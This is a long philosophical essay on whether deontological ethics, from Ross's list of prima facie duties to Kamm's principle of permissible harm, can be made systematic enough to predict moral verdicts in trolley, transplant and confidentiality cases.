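# Can deontology be made systematic enough to model moral judgment?

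## What is the objection?

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which an act can be wrong even when it has the best results, because it breaks a duty or violates a right. Its main rival is consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. Utilitarianism is the version that counts total well-being. Among the best-known deontologists are Immanuel Kant, who held in the eighteenth century that lying is always wrong, and W. D. Ross, who in 1930 published a short list of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Critics have complained for about a century that theories like Ross's are only lists of rules, with no method for deciding which rule applies to a case or which takes priority when two conflict. They conclude that deontology predicts nothing.

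*Deontology*, by Piers Rawling, illustrates the split between consequentialists and deontologists with a case in which killing one innocent person would quell an angry mob and save many other innocent people. A consequentialist might argue that the lives saved outweigh the life taken, while a deontologist might refuse to kill regardless of the consequences. Deontologists can still take consequences into account. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), classed his own theory as deontological and still thought that an ethical doctrine that ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy".

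Deontologists disagree about how firmly duties bind. A constraint is a duty not to treat someone in a certain way even to bring about a better result. For an absolutist, some constraints hold whatever is at stake. On threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, a constraint holds until enough is at stake (thousands of lives, say) and then gives way. Ross's basic duties, which he called *prima facie* duties, always count for or against an act, but other considerations can outweigh them. On Rawling's account, the absolutist's reason not to kill an innocent person has infinite strength, while the threshold deontologist's reason has finite strength, though it can be stronger than the value of the life alone would make it.

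Many deontologists also rely on two distinctions with a long history in Catholic thought, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent an equal one. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm intended as a means or an end is harder to justify than equal harm foreseen as a side effect.

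### Two rules and three cases

The standard test cases go back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In her original story, the driver of a runaway trolley can either run down five workmen or steer onto a side track and kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander who can turn the trolley by throwing a switch. Thomson thought that the bystander in this switch case may do so. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. In the transplant case, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy young man and transplanting his organs. The man has come in for a check-up and declines to donate. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

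*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 70,000 website visitors' answers to the trolley cases. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person to save five in the switch case, and 51% did in the footbridge case. The participants were volunteers, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations. It is harder to attribute the greater support for sacrifice in the switch case to the sample, since it appeared in every country.

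Most deontologists would accept some form of two rules: do not kill, and save lives. Both apply in all three cases, because each act would kill one person and save five. If the rule against killing always takes priority, the bystander may not throw the switch. If the rule to save lives always takes priority, the surgeon may operate. So no fixed ranking of the two rules permits the bystander to act and forbids the surgeon to. A fixed weighting of lives taken against lives saved also fails, since the numbers are the same in each case. Some feature not in the two rules must distinguish the cases.

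Foot herself proposed that killing one is worse than letting five die. This explains why the surgeon must not operate and why the driver may turn, since the driver kills somebody either way. Thomson's counterexample is a bystander who, by doing nothing, kills nobody and merely lets five die. The surgeon is in the same position, yet the bystander seems free to act. Thomson concluded that "kill" and "let die" are "too blunt" to solve the problem. The doctrine of double effect looks more promising, because the workman on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the five, whereas the surgeon and the person on the bridge need their victim's body to save them.

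### Unity, selection and weighing

Critics who call deontology a mere list may have any of three complaints in mind. The first, about unity, is that nothing explains why these duties are on the list and others are not. The second, about selection, is that a deontologist cannot say which duties bear on a given case, for example whether throwing the switch counts as using the workman or only as redirecting a threat. The third, about weighing, is that when several duties bear on a case, nothing determines which prevails. In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, David McNaughton treats unity and weighing as the two standard charges. Selection gets less attention, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) separates the question of how people sort out the most relevant considerations from that of how to model conflicts among them.

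Before Ross, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that the philosopher "seeks unity of principle, and consistency of method". A year after Ross's book came out, H. W. B. Joseph objected that "our obligations are not a heap of unrelated obligations", a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) places first in a line of criticism running to Rawls. McNaughton, who defends Ross, explains the critics' reasoning. If the list of obligations has no structure, nothing explains why an item belongs on it, and people who disagree about an item can only appeal to their intuitions. On this view, a bare list is not a moral theory.

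C. A. Campbell's objection in *Scepticism And Construction* concerns how to weigh conflicting duties. If the duties to tell the truth and to prevent needless suffering are both absolute, someone who can prevent such suffering only by lying both ought and ought not to tell the truth. Campbell granted that Ross's *prima facie* duties avoid this contradiction, since each binds only where no other moral principle complicates the case. But he thought this helped little, because Ross has no standard with unconditional authority for deciding between *prima facie* duties when they conflict. A moralist with one supreme principle has such a standard, and can treat the familiar rules as accumulated wisdom about how to serve that principle. When the rules clash, the moralist can ask which course serves it best. Campbell claimed only a "technical superiority" for such theories, and he conceded that deriving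 the familiar rules from a single principle raises serious difficulties.

Ross and his allies were known as intuitionists. Bernard Williams (1995), in *What does intuitionism imply?*, noted that the term had once stood for a view about how people know moral truths. Rawls later used it for any view with several first principles that can conflict and no explicit method for weighing them against one another. He called the lack of such a method the priority problem.

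In Rawls's illustration, one principle is to produce the greatest total satisfaction and the other is to distribute satisfaction equally. Each possible arrangement of society is a point on a graph, with total satisfaction on one axis and equality on the other. An arrangement that scores higher on both is better. When one arrangement has more satisfaction and another has more equality, the ranking depends on how much weight each principle gets. A person's weights can be drawn as indifference curves, which join arrangements that the person judges equally just. Someone who cares a great deal about equality may put two arrangements on the same curve, while someone who cares more about the total ranks the one with more satisfaction higher, even though both people accept both principles. An intuitionist conception of justice is therefore, in Rawls's phrase, "but half a conception". If people balance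 the principles differently and cannot defend their weights by reasonable ethical criteria, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end".

Rawls did not think intuitionism was irrational, and he allowed that it might be true. He thought a critic could refute it only by producing the criteria that intuitionists believe do not exist. He also did not direct his objection at deontology as such. A consequentialist who recognizes several goods, such as knowledge, beauty and affection, may have to balance them by intuition too. Rawls's own theory is deontological and includes a priority rule, which puts equal liberty ahead of the principle governing economic and social inequalities.

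### Fitting and predicting

The complaint about weighing can be put as a problem of prediction, because anyone allowed to choose the exceptions and weights after seeing the verdict can fit any verdict. Suppose each life saved has a weight of 1, killing one person has a weight of *w*, and the act is permissible when the five lives saved outweigh *w*. If *w* is the same in every case, the model permits all three acts when *w* is below 5 and none otherwise. Neither result distinguishes the bystander from the surgeon. If *w* can vary by case, setting it at 3 for the switch and 10 for the footbridge and the transplant gives the verdicts that deontologists usually defend, but setting it at 10 for the switch and 3 for the other two gives the opposite verdicts just as easily. The model then has three free parameters (numbers fitted to the data rather than derived from the theory) and uses all of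 them to fit three verdicts, so it implies nothing about a fourth case.

Adding exceptions to a principle can make it fit our judgments, just as adjusting weights can. The principle that killing five is worse than killing one might explain why Foot's driver may turn the trolley. Thomson then imagined that the surgeon had poisoned the five patients himself. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people, yet he still may not cut up the young man. So she considered an amended principle that covers only a choice between killing five and killing one "here and now". The amendment excludes the surgeon's case, but Thomson asked why the present tense should matter so much. It also doesn't explain why the bystander may turn the trolley. Some deontologists make such repairs throughout, writing exceptions and priority rules into each duty until no two duties conflict. Many philosophers find this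 policy "after-the-fact and ad hoc", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology, though others regard it as inevitable.

A theory that predicts moral judgments needs a rule for identifying a case's morally relevant features from its description, and a second rule for reaching a verdict from those features. At a minimum, it also needs fewer free parameters than there are cases to explain. A harder test is whether it can predict judgments about cases that weren't used to set those parameters.

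The doctrine of double effect can take this form if *w* is 3 when the death is a side effect and 10 when it is a means. Two numbers then cover the three cases. Thomson's loop variant is a fourth case. The side track circles back toward the five, and the trolley would reach them if the one workman's body did not stop it. His death looks like a means, so the model would forbid turning the trolley. Thomson thought that turning it was permissible, because an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference. In Awad and colleagues' sample, 72% chose to turn it, which is closer to the figure for the switch than for the footbridge. This seems to count against the model, but the researchers also point out that many people find it hard to decide whether the death in the loop is intended or merely foreseen. If defenders can settle that question after seeing the results, they can always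 make the doctrine fit, so the rule for identifying features has to be fixed beforehand.

### What is right and what people judge

Whether deontology is a good model of how people judge is a descriptive question, separate from the normative question of whether it is a good theory of what is right, and the answers can differ. Rawls pointed out that an observer who knows someone's indifference curves can predict that person's judgments, even if no ethical principle lies behind the weights and nothing shows them to be reasonable. A successful model of judgment may therefore leave open whether the judgments are correct. Conversely, a moral theory could be true even if hardly anyone judges by it. Rawling distinguishes "accommodating" theories, which aim to agree with common-sense moral judgments, from "revisionary" ones, which do not. Psychological accounts of the trolley pattern, such as Joshua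 Greene's proposal that two kinds of mental process produce it, primarily address the descriptive question.

Many deontologists use moral judgments as evidence, so they cannot keep the two questions entirely separate. Ross compared the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" to the sense-perceptions that a natural science rests on. If a deontologist argues this way but cannot say which features the convictions depend on, the normative theory has a gap, and so does the psychology.

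Consequentialism is also incomplete until someone adds an account of which things are good and bad, as McNaughton and Rawling (1998) observe in *On Defending Deontology*. Different accounts give different verdicts. A consequentialist who counts killing as bad in itself, in addition to the resulting death, can make it bad enough to condemn the surgeon. If that consequentialist may also adjust the badness from case to case, the theory will fit any pattern of judgments, as the adjustable *w* did. McNaughton and Rawling accept that deontology has more basic principles than consequentialism and that this might be grounds for complaint, but every moral theory has some basic principles.

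A fair comparison is between a deontology with definite duties and weights and a consequentialism with a definite theory of value, for which classical utilitarianism is the obvious candidate. If well-being is the only good and the cases have no further effects, such as a loss of trust in hospitals, a utilitarian must approve of the switch, the push and the transplant alike. Taken as a prediction of people's judgments, this is definite but wrong. Whether it is also wrong about what people ought to do depends on how much their judgments count as evidence, and many utilitarians would give them little weight.

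## Are the basic duties a system or a list?

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, sorted the *prima facie* duties by what gives rise to them. Making a promise creates a duty of fidelity, wronging someone creates a duty of reparation, and accepting a service creates a duty of gratitude. Where happiness does not match merit, or might not, there is a duty of justice to put that right. There is a duty of beneficence because other people could have more virtue, intelligence or pleasure, and a duty of self-improvement because one's own virtue or intelligence could be greater. The last duty, non-maleficence, is not to injure others. Ross offered these seven duties "without claiming completeness or finality", and a few pages later cut them to five.

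Ross reduced two of the seven duties, self-improvement and justice, to beneficence, which he understood as the duty to produce as much good as possible. Virtue and knowledge are equally good in anyone, he argued, so the duty to cultivate them in oneself has the same ground as the duty to cultivate them in others. Pleasure was harder to explain, since people recognize a duty to please others but hardly feel one to please themselves. He suggested that people already want their own pleasure so much that they seldom think about whether they have a duty to pursue it. Justice falls under beneficence because Ross counted happiness in proportion to virtue as a good in its own right. That left beneficence, non-maleficence, fidelity, gratitude and reparation.

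Ross did not think that the other duties could be reduced to beneficence. His main opponent, G. E. Moore, held that an act is right when it produces the most good, including goods other than pleasure. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would allow the promiser to produce 1,001 units for someone else, with all other consequences equal. On Moore's view, the promiser ought to break the promise. Ross thought that only a much bigger difference could justify breaking it. If he was right, a promise matters apart from the good that keeping it will do, so fidelity is not a kind of beneficence.

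### Duties derived from other duties

Many familiar moral rules are missing from Ross's list because he derived them from duties that are on it. For example, he gave three grounds for obeying the law. Citizens owe their country gratitude for the benefits they have received. They have also implicitly promised to obey by living there permanently and calling on the law's protection. And in a fortunate country the laws promote the general good, so beneficence supports obeying them. In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, McNaughton points out that a duty with several grounds can lose some of them. The laws of a very bad government do not promote the general good, so its citizens have a weaker duty to obey.

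Ross derived the duty not to lie from non-maleficence, because a lie normally injures the person who hears it, and from fidelity, because a lie breaks the implicit promise people make on entering a conversation to use words to express their real opinions. Ross thought that much of the duty's strictness came from this promise, so the duty should be much weaker where nobody has made one. A habitual liar has refused to take part in this mutual promise, which releases others from it. A traveller in a strange society who does not know whether its people are friendly or hostile has not yet exchanged such a promise with them.

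McNaughton adds an example in which neither ground applies. In the card game Cheat, players have to lie. A parent who plays it with the children breaks no promise, since the game cancels the usual understanding, and arguably does them no harm. So on Ross's account, nothing counts against these lies. This is a stronger claim than that the fun of the game outweighs a small wrong, and the difference should show in how people feel afterwards. Ross held that people who rightly break a promise to relieve someone's distress still feel compunction and ought to make it up to the promisee, whereas players of Cheat have nothing to make up to each other.

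The derivation therefore helps select the relevant duties, because it gives conditions under which the rule against lying bears on a case. Other derived duties bear on every case of their kind. For example, McNaughton suggests that nobody can be in debt without having at least implicitly promised to repay, so fidelity always counts in favour of paying.

Some philosophers think Ross should have made truthfulness a basic duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ross mentions the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price, and suggests that even a harmless lie can bypass another person's will in an objectionable way. The card game Cheat does not settle the question, because the players have all agreed to the lies. A harmless lie to a habitual liar would be a better test, because there should be no objection to it on Ross's account, but some objection if truthfulness is a basic duty.

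### Too long, too short or merely unconnected

These derivations are the core of McNaughton's answer to the charge that Ross's duties are an unconnected heap. Ross and the utilitarians both try to explain as much of morality as possible with as few general principles as possible, but they disagree about how few are enough. Since Ross meant his list to contain all the basic duties and no others, a critic can argue that it is too long or too short. It is too long if one duty is an instance of another, if two are instances of a third, or if other duties jointly explain one of them, as non-maleficence and fidelity explain the duty not to lie. It is too short if it omits a moral consideration that the listed duties cannot explain.

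Philosophers have considered both removing duties from the list and adding to it. David Phillips would drop non-maleficence and treat the wish to injure someone as an evil in addition to the injury itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this leaves out the idea that it is wrong to harm one person to prevent harm to two. The entry also considers adding a duty of equity, since many people would give scarce intensive-care beds to the worst off even if another allocation had better results. Both disputes rely on argument, which the critics thought a bare list would rule out.

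McNaughton then considers a more cautious critic, who accepts all this but objects that the basic duties are still unconnected. He replies that Euclidean geometry is a system even though it has five axioms, because the axioms work together to cover the subject. The comparison fits derived duties such as obeying the law, which rest on several basic duties at once. It fits verdicts about what is right on the whole less well, because Euclid's axioms entail theorems, while Ross's duties can favour opposite acts. Ross accepted that no principle leads from the duties to a verdict, and he compared reaching one to judging the beauty of a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others.

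McNaughton also looked in Ross's text for further unity among the duties. Ross had contrasted duties based on one's own previous acts with duties based on other people's, and duties to improve other people's condition with duties to improve one's own. Non-maleficence fits into neither pair, and Ross himself gave up the second when he merged self-improvement with beneficence. The categories also don't determine what belongs in them. Kindnesses and injuries are both previous acts of other people, but the scheme doesn't explain why a kindness creates a duty of gratitude while an injury creates no duty of revenge. McNaughton's main objection is that a duty's place in a classification gives nobody a reason to perform it.

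A more promising idea is Ross's remark that people stand to one another as promisee to promiser, creditor to debtor or friend to friend, and that each relation grounds a duty. But beneficence requires no personal relation, only that one person could help another. The claim then means only that every duty rests on some relational fact. Desaulniers (2006) warns in *Rossian Moral Pluralism* that if relationships really did ground every duty, Ross's theory would rest on a single principle of honouring relationships, and he would no longer be a pluralist.

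### Kant's universal-law test

Duties can share a single source and still be distinct. Kant offered a test that someone could apply to each duty separately, which is whether the maxim of an act (the principle on which the agent acts) could be a universal law. Suppose the maxim is to lie whenever a lie will avoid some difficulty. If everyone acted on it, everyone would know that people in difficulty lie, so nobody would believe them and lying would no longer get anyone out of difficulty. The maxim would defeat its own purpose as a universal law, so it is wrong to act on it.

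Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a would-be murderer who asks where a friend is, but Ross thought it permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ross thought Kant relied too heavily on whether an act falls under a rule that everyone could follow, and so neglected other features of the situation.

The result also depends on the wording of the maxim. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan fails the test if the maxim is to make false promises when short of money. But the borrower passes if the maxim is to make false promises when short of money, on the third of May, to a lender named Albert, because so few people would act on it that lenders would still trust borrowers. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that Kant's test is useless without an account of which descriptions of an act are relevant, which is again the problem of selection.

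Kantians can reply that the maxim must be the one the agent actually acts on. This borrower would have lied to any lender on any date, so the particular lender and date are not part of the maxim. The reply excludes contrived descriptions, but it does not help with people who sincerely act on narrow principles. It also makes the verdict depend on the agent's thinking, so two people who tell the same lie in the same circumstances may get different verdicts.

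An older objection, usually traced to Hegel, is that the test is empty. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would collapse, but a world without promises is not contradictory. The test shows that false promises are wrong only if we already assume that the practice ought to exist. The test can also condemn harmless plans. If everyone left home at six to avoid the traffic, leaving at six would no longer avoid it, yet someone who leaves at six for that reason does nothing wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people judge acts by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but even if people do, that would not show that the test yields the right duties.

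### Grounding the duties in respect for persons

In *Kantian Intuitionism as a Framework for the Justification of Moral Judgments*, Audi (2015) turned to another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means and requires treating them as ends. Ross had written that the basic duties need no proof and that nobody can prove them. Audi accepts only the first claim. He defines a proposition as self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and such a proposition can still follow from something else. A review of Audi's 2004 book *The Good in the Right* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits Bertrand Russell with the parallel idea that simple truths of arithmetic could be self-evident even if logicians can deduce them from logic.

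For Audi, treating someone merely as a means is roughly using the person solely as a means while being disposed not to care about any other aspect of the treatment. An employer does this if he orders a timid employee to do a risky job and intends to let the employee struggle alone if it becomes highly dangerous. In another of Audi's cases, where duties conflict, someone makes a promise they don't intend to keep so that the promisee will do a very good thing for a third party. Beneficence favours making the promise, but the promiser is using the promisee and does not care what the promisee will lose when the promise is broken. Audi counts this as a further reason not to make the promise, or to keep it once made. He allows that other reasons may override it, and he does not claim that the formula makes every conflict easy to resolve.

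The reviewer doubted that the formula gives Ross's duties much support, because people understand lying and breaking a promise better than they understand treating humanity as an end. The formula therefore "almost seems to be an empty shell" until someone lists the duties that follow from it. Audi answers that people already know what it is to use somebody as a tool, or to do something purely for the good of somebody they love. The reviewer granted this but thought it was not enough to explain why the duties hold.

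In the transplant case, a callous surgeon who kills the young man for his organs plainly treats him merely as a means. But a surgeon who grieves for him and tries to spare him pain cares about more than his usefulness, and so may escape Audi's definition despite also killing him. Requiring people to treat others as ends does not separate the surgeon from the bystander at the switch either, since neither acts for the good of the person who dies. At least on these rough definitions, the formula does not explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. It did not shorten the list of duties either. Audi's book has ten, including a duty of veracity and a duty to enhance and preserve freedom.

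### Hooker's challenge to pluralism

The philosopher Brad Hooker prefers a consequentialist foundation. On his theory, rule-consequentialism, an act is permissible if the best code of rules permits it. The best code is the one that would have the best expected consequences, counting fairness as well as total well-being, if the overwhelming majority of the next generation accepted it. Hooker takes pluralism seriously as a rival, as Desaulniers reports, but he argues that rule-consequentialism matches people's moral convictions equally well and adds "something extra", a principle that justifies the general duties. He objects that pluralists leave those duties unjustified.

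Hooker also objects that pluralism is indeterminate. Suppose someone proposes chastity, in the sense of no sex outside marriage, as another basic duty. Pluralists cannot reject it just because it may conflict with beneficence, since fidelity may too. Nor can they reject it for lacking a deeper ground, since they say all their basic duties lack one. A rule-consequentialist can ask whether teaching chastity to the next generation would do more good than harm. Hooker's other example is euthanasia. If non-maleficence forbids all physical injury, killing a patient to spare him a painful death breaches it, but on another reading it may not. Hooker suspects that pluralists who choose the reading that would produce more good are reasoning as rule-consequentialists.

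Gaut (1999), in *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism*, replied that a method of justification, reflective equilibrium, can tie the duties together without being one more moral principle. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and particular judgments to one another, and to what they know about the world, until everything fits. Pluralists and their opponents disagree about whether a single moral principle lies behind the duties, so Hooker cannot simply count such a principle as an advantage of his theory. Gaut also denied that the two theories fit ordinary convictions equally well. A rule-consequentialist has to explain parents' special duties to their children by some general fact, such as that children do better when their own parents look after them, whereas most people think the relationship itself matters.

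In discussing euthanasia, Gaut argued that uncontroversial cases are enough to show there is no simple duty not to injure people physically. Surgery on a consenting patient is presumably one such case. Pluralists can therefore settle what non-maleficence forbids without asking which reading of it would do the most good. Euthanasia might still be wrong on other grounds.

Chastity is harder for pluralists. If its defenders think that it prevents harm or keeps faith with a spouse, pluralists can treat it as Ross treated the duty not to lie, and ask whether those grounds hold in a given case. If its defenders insist that it is basic, pluralists can say less. When readers did not find it self-evident that promises bind, Ross could "only ask them to reflect again". Hooker can say more, but only to people who accept his principle, and he defends that principle by reflective equilibrium too.

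Hooker's theory may also be less simple than it looks. Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, agrees that a theory with one basic principle is better than a theory with several, all else equal, but he thinks a gain in simplicity at one point can bring a greater loss elsewhere. In an example he borrows from the philosopher H. A. Prichard, a landslide leaves only one villager unhurt, and he can provide food and shelter for only one person. One of the injured is his father. This fact explains why he ought to help his father rather than a stranger, gives him a reason to do so, and would move a good son to act. It would also give his father a reason to resent being passed over for the stranger. The fact that helping his father makes the world better cannot account for all four, since a father in this position would hardly resent a failure to improve the world. A consequentialist can reply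 that good people need not be moved by whatever makes their acts right. Stratton-Lake thinks this reply breaks a plausible link between justification and motive, and requires two explanations where Ross needs one.

### What a single principle would settle

If a principle chosen on independent grounds implied all of Ross's duties and nothing absurd, that would be good evidence for it, because pluralists would have to call the match a coincidence. Hooker's principle does not yet pass this test, because he defends it partly on the grounds that it fits the convictions it is supposed to explain. Also, nobody can calculate exactly which code would have the best results, so the principle's defenders have some freedom to expect that the code they want would be the best one.

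Moore disagreed with Ross about duty, but he refused to assume that the truth about what is good would be simple. He recognized several kinds of good for much the same reason that Ross recognized several duties. Ross wrote that "loyalty to the facts" matters more than "a hastily reached simplicity". But the facts he meant were moral convictions, which many utilitarians distrust.

A single basic principle may still be useful in practice. Brand-Ballard (2007) argued in *Why One Basic Principle?* that it helps most when people have to decide whether the basic duties support some derived duty. To decide whether to obey a bad law, a follower of Ross has to work out what gratitude, fidelity and beneficence each contribute, while a rule-consequentialist has one question to answer.

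But one question may be no easier to answer than three. Hooker's principle requires comparing fairness with total well-being, so Rawls's priority problem returns within a single principle. The best code would presumably also contain several rules that can conflict. Hooker can say that the right priority between them is the one with the best expected consequences, so people at least know what evidence to look for. For example, people would fear hospitals if surgeons were allowed to kill patients for their organs, which is a good reason for a code to forbid it. It is much harder to predict whether a generation brought up to push strangers off footbridges in emergencies would do more harm than one brought up to turn trolleys.

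A theory also doesn't need a single principle to settle conflicts. Rawls, for example, has two principles of justice and a priority rule that settles any clash between them. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, is that not even a massive benefit to the worst off could justify a trivial violation of a basic right.

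## Which principle applies to a case?

Even a well-organized list of duties does not determine which of them apply to a given case. Suppose a doctor has promised to keep everything a patient says confidential, and the patient then says that he is going to kill his former business partner. Most people would probably want the doctor to warn the partner, but to stay silent if the patient had instead confessed to an affair. Perhaps the promise never covered threats, so only the duty to prevent harm applies. Or perhaps it did cover them, and the duty to prevent harm outweighs it. A deontologist who wants to predict the verdict has to settle which of these is true before knowing the verdict.

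### Exceptions written into the rule

The obvious fix is to add an exception, so that a doctor must keep a patient's confidences unless the patient threatens to kill someone. But people say things in anger that they don't mean, so the threat has to be serious. The police may already be guarding the intended victim, so warning him also has to make him safer. And if he is violent himself, he might respond to the warning by killing the patient first, so the exception needs its own exception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, exceptions to exceptions "are not unusual".

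Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, makes the same point about promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. A promise to do something immoral may give no reason to do it, so the defender of the rule excludes immoral promises. A promise made under duress may give no reason either, so the defender excludes those too. Dancy sees "no obvious stopping point". The defender can hope that critics will eventually stop finding counterexamples, but they might stop only because they can't imagine the remaining ones.

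Dancy also objects that the longer rule no longer states a reason. The doctor's reason to keep quiet about the affair is the promise. The absence of duress is what Dancy calls an enabling condition. The promise would not have been a reason without it, but it is not itself a reason to keep quiet. A finished rule would therefore only guarantee that there is a reason somewhere inside it. This is a good objection to the rule as an explanation of why the doctor should stay silent. It is a weaker objection to the rule as a predictor, because someone predicting verdicts needs only a reliable guarantee.

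Dancy also objects that rules that settle what is right overall leave no room for real conflict. If the rule of confidentiality does not cover threats, nothing counts against warning the partner, and the doctor has no more to regret than a player of Cheat has. Yet many doctors would feel that they had let the patient down, even if they were sure they had done the right thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Richard Holton's way of ending the list. On his proposal, an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning that no other moral principle supersedes the one against lying, given the facts. Similarly, an act would be wrong if it is a breach of confidence and that's it. The rule is short and has no counterexamples, but the doctor cannot apply it without knowing all the other principles and when they take precedence.

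A list of exceptions without such a clause settles the verdict for every kind of case it includes. The doctor still has to judge whether this patient is serious, and has no guidance if the kind of case isn't listed.

### Specification

Henry Richardson proposed a different repair in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). To specify a norm is to narrow it by adding who should act, when, how, why or towards whom. To keep the new norm a version of the original, the additions must be relevant to the original, and whatever complies with the new norm must also comply with the original. Paulo discusses the method in *Specifying Specification* (2016) as a reply to the accusation that applied ethics has no unifying theory.

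The doctor starts with two norms, to keep patients' confidences and to protect people from serious harm. The first might become a duty to keep private what patients reveal for the sake of their treatment, unless secrecy would help them injure somebody. The second might become a duty, when the doctor learns of a serious threat to a particular person, to warn that person or the police and reveal only what the warning requires. The revised norms no longer conflict. Together they also imply that the doctor should tell the partner about the threat but not about the patient's drinking, which ranking the original norms would not settle.

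The questions themselves do little to restrict what goes into a norm. Medieval Catholic casuists, who reasoned about morality case by case, used similar questions to list all the features of an act, only some of which were morally relevant. The borrower who makes false promises on the third of May to a lender named Albert has answered "when" and "to whom". A doctor could likewise narrow the norm of confidentiality so that it covers every patient except this one.

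In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning, Richardson relies on reflective equilibrium, as Gaut did, so a narrowed norm has to cohere with people's other convictions. A norm that let doctors reveal the secrets of patients they disliked would fail this test because it conflicts with treating patients equally and would make every patient wary of talking to doctors.

Other norms are harder to exclude. Suppose a doctor proposes to keep even threats secret and try to talk the patient out of them, because dangerous people will seek treatment only if they trust doctors, and treatment prevents more violence than warnings do. This norm also fits the purposes of medicine, so coherence may not decide between it and the norm that requires a warning, at least until someone finds out what patients would do. The procedure is also partly circular. The norms have to fit the conviction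 that the doctor should warn the partner, among others, so a norm narrowed to produce this verdict gets some support from the verdict itself. The coherence check is only as strong as the other convictions that bear on the norm. It is stronger if a profession writes the norm into its code before the case arises, since nobody can then fit the wording to the case.

Bernard Gert offered a more definite restriction, a list of the features that can affect whether people should generally be allowed to break a moral rule. One feature is whether the violation is intentional or merely knowing. The list limits what anyone can add to a norm, but people can dispute what belongs on it. Anyone who rejects the doctrine of double effect, for example, would want to remove the feature about intention.

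Richardson's later work involved other people in the process. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) explains that two people first work out together how to respect a right whose content is unclear. Their solution then gains wider social acceptance, and finally the moral community ratifies it. One doctor could not complete this process alone, which gives some protection against tailor-made norms. But ratification may come years after the doctor has to decide. Until then, on Richardson's view, the question may have no determinate answer, in which case even a perfect theory could not have predicted one.

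Specification became popular in bioethics, where the standard principles were too abstract to decide cases. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* challenges it with the thesis that nobody can fully state how moral properties depend on nonmoral ones. If that is true, every specified norm will eventually need further narrowing, and the endless list of exceptions becomes an endless series of specifications. A specified norm does determine what to do in the cases it describes, but choosing the specification is left to judgment, and that choice is most of the doctor's problem.

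### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

Frances Kamm relies much more heavily on cases to find principles. She tells readers, in instructions Norcross quotes in *Off Her Trolley?*, to consider as many of their own judgments about cases as necessary and to assume that some principle accounts for all of them. She warns them against dismissing a judgment as an error just because it conflicts with a simple principle, and tells them to "be prepared to be surprised" by the principle that emerges.

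Someone using this method on the doctor's problem would vary the case. If the patient confesses to a killing he committed long ago, perhaps the doctor should stay silent, which suggests that confidentiality gives way only to future wrongs. But if the patient is a bus driver who has undiagnosed seizures and refuses to stop driving, it seems that the doctor may tell the bus company, even though the driver plans no wrong. So the principle should mention future harm instead. The principle may have to change again if the patient reveals that his brother is planning a murder, because the patient would not be the one causing the harm.

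Kamm's best-known result, the principle of permissible harm, is about acts that cause a greater good but also a lesser evil to bystanders. Roughly, such an act can be permissible if the evil results from the good itself, or from something that has the good as its "noncausal flip side". It is impermissible if the evil results from a mere means to the good.

In the switch case, if nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's turning away and their being safe are two sides of one change, not a cause and its later effect. The turned trolley then kills the workman. The bystander may throw the switch because the workman's death results from something whose flip side is the good, the five's safety. In the footbridge case, pushing the man is impermissible because the push is a means that stops the trolley only later, and he dies because of it.

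The doctrine of double effect gives the same two verdicts, but it differs from Kamm's principle in other cases. Suppose a bystander can stop the trolley only by setting off a grenade, and a fragment will kill someone standing nearby. This death isn't needed to save the five, so it is a side effect, and double effect could allow it. Kamm thinks setting off the grenade is wrong, and her principle explains this because the death results from a mere means. In another of her cases, a bystander can swing the five out of the trolley's path on a large turntable, but their movement will start a rockslide that kills someone. Here the death results from the five being moved to safety, so her principle can permit it.

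None of this bears directly on the doctor's promise, because the person the warning would harm is the one making the threat, but the principle does apply if the case includes a bystander. Suppose the patient has hidden a bomb in an office where five people work, and the doctor can get them out only by setting off the fire alarm. The noise will give a frail neighbour a fatal heart attack. The alarm is a mere means of saving the five, and it causes the neighbour's death, so the doctor must not sound it. Now suppose the noise is harmless, but once the five are safely outside, they will stand on an old terrace that will collapse onto the neighbour. In this version the death results from the five being safe, so sounding the alarm may be permissible. The neighbour dies and the five live in both versions, and it is hard to believe the difference matters so much.

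A similar difficulty arises in war. If bombing an arms factory will kill civilians nearby, the principle seems to forbid the bombing when flying pieces of the bomb would kill them, but may allow it when flying pieces of the factory would. This is because destroying the factory is the good the bombers are after, while the bomb's explosion is only a means to it. But destroying the factory is itself only a means to winning the war, so it is unclear why it should count as the good rather than as another means.

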